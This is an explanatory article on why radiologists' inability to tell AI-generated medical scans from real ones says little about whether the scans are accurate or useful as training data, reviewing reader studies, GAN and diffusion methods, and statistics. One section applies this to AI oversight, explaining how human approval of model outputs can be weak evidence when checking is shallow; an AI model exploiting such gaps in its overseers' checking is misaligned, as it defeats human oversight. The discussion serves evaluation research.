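# Why expert inability to spot AI outputs is weak evidence of their correctness

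## What does it mean that an expert cannot spot an AI output?

Generative models are programs that learn from examples how to produce new ones, and some can make medical scans that belong to no patient. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, DuMont Schütte, Hetzel and colleagues (2021) showed nine radiologists a mix of real and generated brain scans, and the radiologists did no better than chance at telling them apart. Yet when the team trained programs to recognise brain haemorrhages, those trained on generated scans did worse on real patients' scans than those trained on real scans.

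Whether an AI made an output, whether the output contains an error, and whether it serves its purpose are three separate questions. An answer to the first is a provenance judgement, and it is weaker evidence about the other two than one might expect. The radiologists' result therefore doesn't establish that the scans are good.

An English translation of a German medicine leaflet might read perfectly well but give the dose as one tablet every eighteen hours instead of every eight. A reader who knows no German will find nothing wrong with it, and probably can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. If she learned that a person did, the dose would still be wrong. Whether a translation is free of errors is also a separate question from whether it serves its purpose. A patient can still take the tablets properly by following a leaflet that misspells the manufacturer's street, while a flawless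 translation is no use to a patient whose box holds a different drug.

Some radiology studies ask the same people to interpret images and, as a separate task, to judge whether they are real. In *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, three radiologists looked at X-rays of the lower shin bone, some of them showing a type of fracture that matters in suspected child abuse. They diagnosed the fractures accurately, but their accuracy in telling real images from synthetic ones (made by a generative model) ranged from 45% to 58%. Under the procedure in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists first describe what they see on chest X-rays without knowing that any are synthetic, and about ten days later they sort real from synthetic.

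Other researchers treat whether an image looks real and whether it is medically accurate as the same question. *Multi-Conditioned Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model (mDDPM) for Medical Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that three radiologists who sorted lung CT images into real and generated were right 45.56% of the time, and describes this as a test of whether the model generates "medically accurate" images. But an image can pass for a real patient's scan and still be medically wrong.

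Although a synthetic scan depicts no real patient, it can still be wrong if it shows anatomy that no body has or doesn't match its label. The label matters because DuMont Schütte and colleagues, like most people who want synthetic scans for training, gave the program a label such as "subdural haemorrhage" and had it generate a scan to match. If the scan shows no such bleeding, anything that learns from the pair learns something false, however real the scan looks.

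### Where the images come from

Researchers want synthetic scans because hospitals hold back real ones for legal, ethical, technical and financial reasons, as Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks*, a review of 164 papers on cancer imaging. Most early work, including the brain scans above, used a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*.

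A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, real or generated, and outputs a probability that it came from the real collection. Training alternates between them:

1. The discriminator receives a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and the training algorithm adjusts it so that its probabilities rise for the real images and fall for the generated ones.
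2. The algorithm then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator assigns its images a higher probability of being real.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side forcing the other to improve. They also worked out where the contest should end. Write p_real(x) for how common an image x is in the real data, and p_gen(x) for how common it is in the generator's output. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator assigns x the probability

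D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)).

So an image that is three times as common in the real data as in the generated data gets 0.75. If the generator reproduced the real frequencies exactly, every image would get 0.5, and even a perfect discriminator could only guess. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Reaching it in practice is hard, and Osuala and colleagues still called it an open research problem in 2022.

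The discriminator also classifies images as real or generated. Training pushes the generator to remove the differences the discriminator can detect, but the basic procedure does not check a haemorrhage against medical knowledge. A haemorrhage in an impossible place counts against the generator only if the discriminator has learned to associate it with generated images.

Developers train a diffusion model by gradually adding noise to real images until only noise is left, while a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the network starts from fresh noise and removes it step by step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) sets out the theory. According to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), diffusion models came to prominence after GANs and improved on the best image quality of the time. Many of the newer medical studies use them.

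### The visual Turing test

In a visual Turing test, experts look at a mix of real and synthetic images and say which is which. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a human's (*Analyzing Tumors by Synthesis*, 2024). In a fairly typical example by DuMont Schütte and colleagues, each radiologist labelled 50 real and 50 synthetic images without knowing the split. Guessing would get 50% right on average. Nine radiologists did no better than that on brain scans of 128 by 128 pixels, and five averaged 53.2% at 256 by 256.

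Test designs vary, which makes scores hard to compare. In *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks?* (2017), two radiologists, with 13 and 4 years of experience, looked at lung nodules in grids of 36. They knew a grid might be all real, all generated or mixed, and they saw only the nodules, with no patient history or symptoms. Ferreira, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy*, asked five radiologists to rate images from 1 (completely realistic) to 10 (completely unrealistic) and counted anything above 5 as "synthetic". They ran the test once with single slices and once with whole three-dimensional scans, which the radiologists could open in a viewer of their choice.

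On an even mix of real and synthetic images, someone who answers "real" every time scores exactly 50%, about the same as someone who guesses. One radiologist in *Analyzing Tumors by Synthesis* came close to doing this, labelling most of the synthetic tumours as real. From a score near 50% alone, we can conclude that these people, with these images and this much information, did not separate the two groups, but we can't tell whether they looked hard and found no difference or hardly suspected that any were synthetic.

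Passing the test also doesn't show that an output is useful, and some researchers who run it acknowledge this. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), neuroradiologists and spine surgeons distinguished synthetic neck X-rays from real ones with near-chance accuracy. The researchers list task-based tests of usefulness as their next step.

### Downstream utility

Downstream utility is how well an output serves its purpose. Synthetic scans are usually meant for training other models. To measure their utility, researchers train one model on synthetic images and an otherwise identical one on real images, then test both on real images that neither has seen. DuMont Schütte and colleagues matched the two training sets in size and mix of diagnoses.

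For a model that detects disease in scans, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, there are 10,000 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one, and an AUROC of 0.90 means the model ranks 9,000 of those pairs correctly. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

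On this measure, the loss from using the better of the two GANs that DuMont Schütte and colleagues tested was 0.065 on brain scans and 0.021 on chest X-rays. The brain figure means about 650 more pairs in the wrong order out of every 10,000. It is an average over many experiments, most of them at 32 by 32 pixels, so it doesn't exactly describe the images the radiologists sorted. But the gap widened for this GAN as the resolution rose from 32 to 128 pixels, so low resolution is unlikely to have caused it. The team considered the radiologists' failure consistent with the fairly small gaps, which seems reasonable for the chest X-rays. It seems less reasonable for the brain scans, where the loss was 0.065 even though the radiologists performed at chance.

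An output can also be easy to identify as AI-generated and still be useful. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) generated chest X-rays with Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. The raw images were easy to identify because they carried digital watermarks and had the wrong framing. A pneumonia classifier trained on them nonetheless reached an AUROC of 0.865 on one collection of real X-rays, compared with 0.908 for a classifier trained on real images. On a second collection, the scores were 0.643 and 0.845. The generated images were equally identifiable in both comparisons, but their usefulness depended on which patients the classifier was tested on.

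Other models outline an organ or a tumour, a task called segmentation. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Ferreira and colleagues' model for outlining head and neck tumours on CT scored 0.55 on real patients when trained on real scans, and 0.06 when trained on synthetic ones. If the true and predicted tumours each cover 100 pixels, they share 55 pixels at a score of 0.55 and 6 at a score of 0.06. For brain tumours on MRI, the scores were 0.89 and 0.83, so the drop from training on synthetic scans depends heavily on the task.

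AUROC and Dice each measure only part of a model's performance. AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so a model that overstates everyone's risk can have the same AUROC as one whose probabilities are accurate. Peng and colleagues found that several of their models trained on synthetic images ranked patients about as well as their counterparts trained on real data, but tended to overestimate risk.

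In these studies, "clinical utility" nearly always means how well a trained model performs on real images, not whether any patient got better. Peng and colleagues use the phrase for decision curve analysis, which calculates whether acting on a model's predictions would bring more net benefit than treating everybody or treating nobody. This is closer to clinical practice than AUROC, but it is still calculated on existing images, and no one's treatment changed. Skandarani, Jodoin and Lalande (2021) also tested whether heart specialists could spot synthetic scans, and they acknowledge in *GANs for Medical Image Synthesis* that they judge "medical worth" by a proxy task.

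### The same inference in AI oversight

Developers of AI systems face a version of the radiologists' problem whenever they rely on people to judge outputs. In learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, so people don't have to judge every output. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep human supervision reliable when the work is too hard for people to judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs, and they expect the solutions to build on learning from human feedback. As of October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from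 Automated AI Research*, knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

When people accept or reward an output because nothing seemed wrong with it, they infer that it is probably right because a competent evaluator found no fault. This inference is common and often reasonable. If an accountant goes through a set of books and finds no mistake, the owner has some reason to trust the books. Bodkin and colleagues take a much harder line on AI-written research and code, calling approval without comprehension "meaningless". That seems too strong as a general rule, since even a reviewer who doesn't fully understand a program may notice that it crashes. But they are right that an approval is no stronger evidence than the checking behind it, and that checking may be less thorough than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises the possibility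 that even highly trained judges start out assuming that the model is competent, because someone is paying them to evaluate it.

The radiology experiments bear on this inference somewhat indirectly, because a radiologist in a visual Turing test judges where an image came from, whereas an overseer is supposed to look for errors. The tasks overlap, since odd anatomy or a missing blood vessel is both a flaw and a clue that the image is fake. But a harmless watermark settles an image's origin, and a wrong diagnosis on an otherwise ordinary scan may reveal nothing about where the scan came from. In either task, how much a verdict of "nothing wrong" should raise confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that verdict is when the output is correct than when it is flawed.

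## How well can radiologists tell synthetic images from real ones?

In most experiments, radiologists tell synthetic images from real ones better than chance, but they still get many wrong. Average scores are mostly between 50% and 80%, and some individuals do much better. The nine radiologists who performed at chance on brain scans are therefore near the bottom of the range.

### The main reader studies

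In March 2026, the journal *Radiology* published one of the larger experiments, by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues. Seventeen radiologists from six countries read 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). ChatGPT made 77 of the synthetic images, which covered many parts of the body. RoentGen, a diffusion model built for chest X-rays, made the other 55.

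The radiologists first rated the quality of the ChatGPT images and 77 real ones and gave diagnoses, without knowing the study's purpose. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed unprompted that some images were AI-generated. Once told the purpose, the radiologists sorted real from synthetic images with a mean accuracy of 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%) on this set and 70% on the RoentGen set, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Individual accuracy on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%.

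The 41% and 75% figures don't show how much the warning improved performance, because the first is the share of radiologists who mentioned AI before the warning and the second is the share of correct answers after it. A radiologist who spotted a single odd image could count towards the 41%. The warning probably did help, since ten of the 17 radiologists had not mentioned AI before it.

Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh tested far more people with far fewer images. In their survey, published in *Clinical Radiology* in July 2026, 182 radiologists classified 20 AI-generated and 10 real images online. They got a median of 77.8% right, according to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*. Answering "AI" every time would have scored 67%, so 77.8% is less impressive than it looks. But the radiologists also recognised 83.4% of the real images, whereas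 always answering "AI" would have identified none of them. The researchers made the synthetic images with a version of Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image model, which they had adapted using only 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan. Images from a newer or more thoroughly trained model might have been harder to detect.

Radiologists scored much lower on body CT. Park, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, trained a GAN on 11,755 scans and showed ten radiologists 150 real and 150 synthetic slices, with no time limit. The radiologists classified 59.4% of the slices correctly overall, with 66.8% accuracy on the real slices and 51.9% on the synthetic ones.

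The neck X-rays in *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* were harder still. Eight specialists, all members of the study team, tried to pick the one real X-ray in each of 50 sets of four images. They succeeded 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Recognising the real X-ray in about one set out of 19 and guessing at the rest would, on average, give the same result.

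However, before the test, the researchers removed synthetic images with implausible anatomy, such as a windpipe behind the spine. When they applied the same screen to 27,000 images for public release, about a quarter failed, leaving 20,063. So the specialists could hardly recognise the synthetic images they saw, but those images had all passed the screen and were not a random sample of the generator's output.

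*Eyes Tell the Truth* provides the main contrary evidence. In it, 16 radiologists sorted 30 real chest X-rays from 30 synthetic ones made by RoentGen. Individually, they caught 74% of the synthetic images and recognised 86% of the real ones. A majority vote on each image raised accuracy to 96.7%, or 58 of 60 images. The radiologists achieved these results even though another radiologist had already removed the least realistic images. The paper concludes that generators cannot yet make highly realistic X-rays, roughly the opposite of the neck X-ray team's conclusion.

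### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the images. In the Edinburgh survey, radiologists correctly classified 91% of X-rays and 88% of ultrasound images, but only 77% of MRI and 70% of CT images. Even within one type of scan, some parts of the body are harder to fake. In Park and colleagues' study, readers caught 77% of synthetic slices from the junction of the chest and abdomen, where several organs crowd together and move with each breath, compared with 42% to 60% elsewhere in the trunk. The most common giveaway was a blood vessel with a strange course or width, usually in the liver. Tordjman's team found that synthetic X-rays often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines.

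Detection also depends on the generator and how people use it. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, clinicians spotted nearly every image from an older type of GAN but mistook more than three-quarters of those from diffusion models for real or lightly altered photographs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two recent general-purpose generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google, in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. Four radiologists caught 56.1% of the images generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a healthy person's real X-ray. The second kind is probably harder to spot because the generator can keep the ribs, noise and shades of grey from the original and has to invent only the disease.

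Resolution probably matters too, though its effect is hard to isolate. The neck X-rays measured 256 by 256 pixels, while a clinical X-ray usually has well over a thousand pixels on each side, so both the real and synthetic images lacked fine bone texture. But Park and colleagues used 512 by 512 pixels, the normal size of a CT slice, and their readers still scored only 59.4%.

The evidence on viewing time is weaker. The radiologists in *Eyes Tell the Truth* spent about eight seconds on each image when sorting real from synthetic, and about 30 seconds when diagnosing. They sorted the images well, while Park and colleagues' readers did worse with unlimited time. This doesn't mean that extra time is useless, because the images were different and the radiologists in *Eyes Tell the Truth* had already studied theirs once for the diagnosis. An experiment would have to vary the viewing time on the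 same images to show whether it helps.

Years of experience made little difference. Tordjman's team found no correlation between experience and accuracy among radiologists with 0 to 40 years in practice. In Park and colleagues' study, readers with under five years of experience scored 58.0%, those with five to ten scored 60.5%, and those with more than ten scored 59.8%. The Edinburgh survey found no effect either. Relevant expertise helped somewhat. In the Edinburgh survey, radiologists whose specialty matched the image got 80.7% right, compared with 76.9% for the others, and bone and joint specialists did best in Tordjman's study. In *Generative augmentations for improved cardiac ultrasound segmentation using diffusion models*, cardiologists picked the synthetic image out of a pair 63.7% of the time, while engineers and clinical researchers did so 53.3% of the time.

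A likely explanation is that years of reading real scans teach radiologists what disease looks like but give them little practice spotting the mistakes that generators make. After Park and colleagues taught readers to recognize those mistakes, the two most experienced readers caught 62.0% of the synthetic slices, up from 47.3%, and wrongly flagged about as many real ones as before. They saw the same 300 slices both times, so memory may account for some of the gain.

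Pooling readers' answers made the largest difference in *Eyes Tell the Truth*, because a majority vote can be more accurate than a single reader. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512 for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384 for exactly two). With 15 such readers, the majority is right 99.6% of the time.

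Voting helps much less with an image that fools most radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* lists the most convincing images in the Edinburgh survey. The two hardest were head CTs, which 24% and 43% of radiologists classified correctly. A majority vote of all 182 radiologists would have got both wrong and the other 18 synthetic images right. So a group of experts can often spot a synthetic image that one expert misses, but not always.

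### What a score near 50% establishes

In *Multi-Conditioned Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model (mDDPM) for Medical Image Synthesis*, three radiologists each judged whether 30 lung CT images were real or synthetic. They got 41 of 90 answers right, or 45.6%. The paper counts this as a pass because the score is close to 50%. How much do 90 answers tell us about the radiologists' real ability?

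A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true accuracies that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion p from n independent answers, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that gives

0.456 ± 1.96 × √(0.456 × 0.544 / 90) = 0.456 ± 0.103,

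or about 35% to 56%. The data are compatible with pure guessing. They are also compatible with readers who are right 55% of the time.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the 90 answers are not independent. The radiologists judged images from the same set of 30, and an image that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others. If they agreed on every image, the 90 answers would contain no more information than 30, and the interval would run from 28% to 63%.

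In an ordinary significance test, researchers start by assuming that the readers are guessing. They reject that assumption only if guessing would be very unlikely to produce scores so far from 50%, and the usual cutoff is a 5% chance. In a small study, even people with some ability often score too low to meet that cutoff. With 90 independent answers, a group would need at least 55 correct. Readers whose true accuracy was 60% would fall short slightly more than half the time, and the researchers would report no significant difference from chance. Such a result therefore doesn't show that the readers were guessing.

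Some published claims rest on much less data. In *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment*, two experts each sorted 20 photographs of the inner eyelid as real or synthetic, and scored 50% and 60%. The paper concludes that neither could reliably tell the difference, but the same formula gives an interval of about 39% to 81% for the expert who scored 60%.

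Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It works like this:

1. Before collecting any data, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest departure from guessing that they would consider unimportant. Suppose they choose five percentage points.
2. They start from the assumption that the readers' true accuracy lies outside the range from 45% to 55%.
3. They give up that assumption only if the data rule out both 45% or lower and 55% or higher, each with an error rate of 5%. In practice, the 90% confidence interval must fit entirely between 45% and 55%.

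For the lung CT images, the 90% interval runs from about 37% to 54%, so the study fails this test. It would have failed even with exactly 45 correct answers out of 90, because the interval would still extend almost nine points on either side of 50%. Even if the readers were guessing, researchers would need about 860 independent answers for an 80% chance of passing. They would need fewer answers with a wider margin, but passing would then support a weaker claim.

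Few of these studies set a margin in advance. One that did, *High-Fidelity Synthesis of Temporomandibular Joint Cone-Beam Computed Tomography Images*, asked two dentists to rate the realism of real and generated scans of the jaw joint. The researchers decided beforehand that the generated scans would count as no worse if they scored at most one point lower on average, and the confidence intervals ruled out a larger deficit. This non-inferiority test, the one-sided version of an equivalence test, is the right kind of analysis, but two dentists are too few to show much about what other dentists would see, and an average rating can hide individual scans that are obviously synthetic.

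By this standard, the neck X-ray study contains better evidence than the argument it makes. It calls the images "statistically indistinguishable" because eight specialists' realism ratings did not differ significantly, which is the inference that equivalence testing is meant to replace. The 400 attempts to pick the real X-ray are more informative. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% interval around the 29.0% success rate runs from about 25% to 33%. The top of that range corresponds to recognising the real image in about 11% of the sets and guessing on the rest. The data therefore suggest that any ability the specialists had was small, though they don't prove that the specialists were guessing.

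An average near 50% can also hide people who are good at the task. The 11 dental reviewers in *CBMNet* averaged 54.45% on 100 X-rays, but one scored 72%. Guessing would produce a score that high about once in 100,000 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain it, even with 11 reviewers. One of Park and colleagues' ten readers got 73% of 300 slices right. In both studies, real and synthetic images differed visibly, and most of the experts missed the difference.

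### Hits and false alarms

Accuracy also reflects both how well readers can tell the images apart and how willing they are to call an image synthetic. To separate the two, researchers count hits (synthetic images called synthetic) and false alarms (real images called synthetic). A reader who can't tell the difference will call both kinds of image synthetic at the same rate, whether that is 5% or 95%, so the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate is a simple measure of ability.

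| Study | Hits | False alarms | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eyes Tell the Truth* | 74% | 14% | 60 |
| Edinburgh survey, from EMJ | 75.0% | 16.6% | 58 |
| Wang and colleagues | 45.0% | 7.6% | 37 |
| Park and colleagues | 51.9% | 33.2% | 19 |

Park and colleagues' readers caught a larger share of the synthetic images than Wang and colleagues' readers did, but they were worse at telling synthetic images from real ones. They also called a third of the real images synthetic, so many of their correct calls on the synthetic images were probably lucky.

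The table also shows that the readers in Park and colleagues' study had a modest ability to tell synthetic slices from real ones. They answered "synthetic" about 43% of the time, so by guessing they would have caught about 43% of the synthetic slices, but they caught 51.9%. Park and colleagues call the images indistinguishable from real ones because 51.9% is not significantly different from the 50% expected from random guessing. But 50% is the right comparison only for readers who answer "synthetic" half the time.

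Radiologists are often reluctant to call any image synthetic, which pulls their accuracy towards 50% when half the images are synthetic. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of the synthetic MRI images and 16.7% of the real ones as synthetic. Their accuracies were 48.7% and 52.0%. The radiologists who looked at the lung CT images did not know that half were synthetic and flagged an image only if something in it looked wrong. They flagged 20 of the 90 images, and 14 of those were real. An equivalence test would not fix this problem, because with enough images, people who answer "real" to everything would pass it.

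Wang and colleagues retested their radiologists on synthetic images they had missed, showing each one beside a real X-ray of the same disease and telling them that exactly one of the two was synthetic. The radiologists picked out 79.1% of the images from OpenAI's generator and 84.4% of those from Google's, where guessing would give 50%. So they had missed these images even though most contained clues they could see. The experiment can't show whether having a real X-ray for comparison helped them or they only needed a push to call something synthetic. The more experienced radiologists tended to do better. The one with 20 years in practice got 98.4% right on the OpenAI images and the one with four years got 61.3%, but four radiologists are too few to establish a trend.

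Comparison does not always help this much. The specialists in the neck X-ray study also saw real and synthetic images together, but they stayed close to chance. Because they had to choose, a general reluctance to say "synthetic" cannot explain their 29.0% result, which makes it better evidence of inability than a similar result from readers who saw one image at a time.

### When synthetic images are rare

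Reader studies usually include many synthetic images because researchers need enough of them to measure detection. In most of the studies above, half the images were synthetic, and in Wang and colleagues' study, 80% were. In a clinic, nearly every scan comes from a patient, so a radiologist who calls a scan synthetic is more likely to be wrong than in these studies, even if the rates of hits and false alarms stay the same.

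Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is synthetic, and radiologists perform as they did for Wang and colleagues, flagging 45% of synthetic images and 7.6% of real ones. Out of 100,000 X-rays, they would flag 45 of the 100 synthetic ones and about 7,590 of the 99,900 real ones, so only about one flag in 170 would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, about 86% of their flags would be correct.

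Nearly all the X-rays that the radiologists accept as real are real, mainly because few of the X-rays they review are synthetic. Of the roughly 92,400 they accept, 55 (0.06%) are synthetic, compared with 0.1% of all the X-rays before review.

In practice, the rates would probably not stay the same. No hospital could investigate 7.6% of its genuine X-rays as possible forgeries, so radiologists would have to flag images less readily and would catch fewer synthetic ones. They would also have less reason to look for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of synthetic images in their test may have affected how vigilant their readers were. In Tordjman's study, ten of the 17 radiologists failed to notice that AI-generated images were present, even though half of the X-rays they viewed were synthetic.

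## Do synthetic images that look real also work?

Some do, but how real an image looks is only a rough guide to whether it works. Few researchers have measured realism and usefulness on the same images. In one case, radiologists could hardly tell synthetic brain scans from real ones, but the synthetic scans made clearly worse training data. In another, a clinician could usually recognise synthetic chest X-rays, but they trained a model nearly as well as real ones.

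### Measuring both in one study

Skandarani and colleagues trained six kinds of GAN on three collections of real images: MRI slices of the heart, CT slices of the liver and photographs of the retina. Each GAN then produced 10,000 synthetic images, each paired with an outline of the relevant anatomy. The team trained a segmentation model on each synthetic set and another on the real images, and tested all the models on real images.

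On heart MRI, the model trained on images from StyleGAN, one of the two strongest GANs in the study, reached a Dice score of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the model trained on real images. On liver CT, the scores were 0.36 and 0.72.

The team also gave four heart specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, a visual Turing test with 50 real and 50 synthetic heart images. They averaged 60% accuracy. If we treat their 400 answers as independent, the 95% interval is 55% to 65%, so they could probably recognise some of the synthetic images, though not many.

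The heart images that specialists struggled to recognise as synthetic were almost as useful as real ones. The specialists never saw a liver scan, so nobody knows whether the liver images would have fooled a radiologist. We therefore can't combine these results to conclude that images good enough to fool experts cut a model's score in half. The specialists also saw images from only one GAN, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the GANs that people find more convincing make better training data.

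The liver result is partly a failure of StyleGAN. SPADE, a GAN that generates an image to match an outline, reached 0.61 on the same task. Skandarani and colleagues also chose their GANs' settings mostly by an automatic realism score, so other settings might have produced more useful images. The 0.02 gap on heart MRI is too small to mean much. Adding rotated, shifted and flipped copies of the real liver scans, a standard way to enlarge a training set, lowered the liver score by the same amount, from 0.72 to 0.70.

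DuMont Schütte and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison because they measured both realism and usefulness on brain CT and chest X-rays. At the highest resolution shown to them, radiologists were close to chance at telling real brain scans from synthetic ones, but were right 71.0% of the time on chest X-rays. Yet training on the synthetic brain scans reduced AUROC three times as much as training on the synthetic X-rays. The tasks may explain part of that difference, since a haemorrhage on a small brain image may be harder to reproduce than the findings on a chest X-ray.

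Comparing the team's two GANs avoids this problem, because both made images of the same kind for the same task. The researchers judged the older GAN's images to be only marginally worse at 128 by 128 pixels. Yet the older GAN's average loss was more than twice as large on both collections (0.137 against 0.065 on brain scans, and 0.050 against 0.021 on chest X-rays). The researchers attributed most of the newer GAN's advantage to a better way of tying each image to its label. Their judgement of the images was informal, and they ran the visual Turing test only on the newer GAN, but the older GAN's images were much less useful despite looking only slightly worse.

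### Realistic images without the intended disease

A synthetic image can look real and still not show what its label says. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) tested this in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*. They used 160 real chest X-rays, 160 generated by a GAN and 160 generated by the diffusion model RoentGen. Each image was labeled as showing or not showing one of four abnormalities. The readers were a radiologist with 13 years of experience and two residents.

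In the first task, the readers saw a real and a synthetic X-ray side by side and said which was synthetic. They declined to choose for about 42% of the pairs. When they did choose, they were right 50.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. They did much better on a few kinds of image. For RoentGen's X-rays without lung opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung), they were right 80% of the time when they chose, mainly because many of those images cut off part of the lungs.

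In the second task, the readers saw one labeled image at a time and said whether the label was right. The table gives the share of images in which they saw the abnormality, first for images meant to show it and then for images that were not.

| Abnormality | Real | GAN | RoentGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 42% / 7% | 7% / 7% | 27% / 38% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 48% / 37% | 40% / 21% | 92% / 78% |
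| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 70% / 5% | 61% / 2% | 83% / 2% |
| Enlarged heart | 85% / 30% | 93% / 20% | 100% / 47% |

Both generators failed on lung opacity. The readers saw it in 7.4% of the GAN images that were supposed to have it, compared with 41.7% of the real ones. They saw it just as often in GAN images that were supposed to be free of it. With RoentGen, they saw it more often in the images that were supposed to be free of it than in those that were supposed to have it.

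Both generators depicted pleural effusion well, and the GAN also depicted enlarged hearts well. RoentGen's hearts always looked enlarged when they were supposed to, but they also looked enlarged in nearly half of the images that were supposed to show a normal heart. A single realism score for all these images would hide the differences between diseases.

Schuit and colleagues warn that their samples were small. Three readers each viewed about 20 images of each kind, and they identified lung opacities in about 4 of 54 readings of the GAN's images and 25 of 60 readings of real ones. The X-rays were also only 256 by 256 pixels, far fewer than in a clinic, and the readers could not adjust the contrast, which matters for spotting opacities. The low resolution and fixed contrast probably explain why the readers missed more than half of the opacities in real X-rays, but not why they did so much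 worse on the GAN's images, which they viewed under the same conditions.

The 50.4% figure covers both generators and all four abnormalities, not just the lung opacity images. The team also didn't train a model on the images. A program might find traces of opacity that the readers couldn't see, but it would be risky to count on that.

Peng and colleagues found a similar problem in ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. They used the generator Nano Banana to make images of people with higher and lower body mass index (BMI), and an ultrasound expert rated the images' clinical plausibility 4.00 out of 5 on average. Shown 50 pairs, the expert correctly picked the higher-BMI image in 18, picked the wrong one in 16 and could not decide in 16. The expert rated images meant to differ in age slightly less plausible, at 3.82, but chose correctly in two-thirds of the pairs where they made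 a choice. So the images that looked more plausible to this expert were worse at showing the intended difference.

Oddly, adding the synthetic images of people with lower BMI to real training data still helped a little. The average error of a model that predicts BMI from ultrasound fell from 1.85 to 1.80 points. Peng and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model learned something about BMI from the images or benefited from some other feature they had.

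### Recognisable images that still work

The same team's chest X-rays are the best example of images that look synthetic but work fairly well. One clinician sorted 50 generated and 50 real X-rays with 76% accuracy. With 100 answers, the 95% interval is about 68% to 84%, which is well above chance, but one clinician's result doesn't show how well others would do.

Peng and colleagues cropped the bottom 30% of each generated X-ray before training to remove the watermark and correct the framing. A pneumonia classifier trained on 220 of these images reached an AUROC of 0.877 on 14,863 real X-rays, compared with 0.908 for one trained on 220 real images. On a second collection, the scores were 0.792 and 0.845. Neither difference was statistically significant.

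These results don't show that the synthetic images were as good as real ones. The team says it did not design the experiments to establish that, and the AUROC estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the synthetic-trained classifier on the first collection runs from 0.843 to 0.910. The synthetic images were also compared with only 220 real X-rays, and a developer with thousands of real images would have less use for synthetic ones. Calibration was mixed, with the classifier trained on real images giving more accurate probabilities of disease on the first collection and the one trained on synthetic images doing so on the second.

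Some of the features that made the images look artificial mattered for training. Cropping raised the AUROC from 0.643 to 0.792 on the second collection but made little difference on the first.

In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) used 88 people's ratings of how realistic satellite images looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also trained models to mark forests, fields, buildings and other land cover, and scored the models with F1, given here as a percentage. For this task, F1 is the same calculation as the Dice score.

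| Training images | Realism rating | F1 on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.54 | 76.5 |
| StyleGAN3 | 3.43 | 73.2 |
| StyleGAN3, varied selection | 3.28 | 74.8 |
| U-Net GAN | 2.96 | 54.3 |

The varied selection of StyleGAN3 images trained better models than the other StyleGAN3 set, although it had a third as many images and people rated them as less realistic. Individual ratings varied a lot, so the 0.15 gap in realism could easily have arisen by chance, even with 200 ratings of each set.

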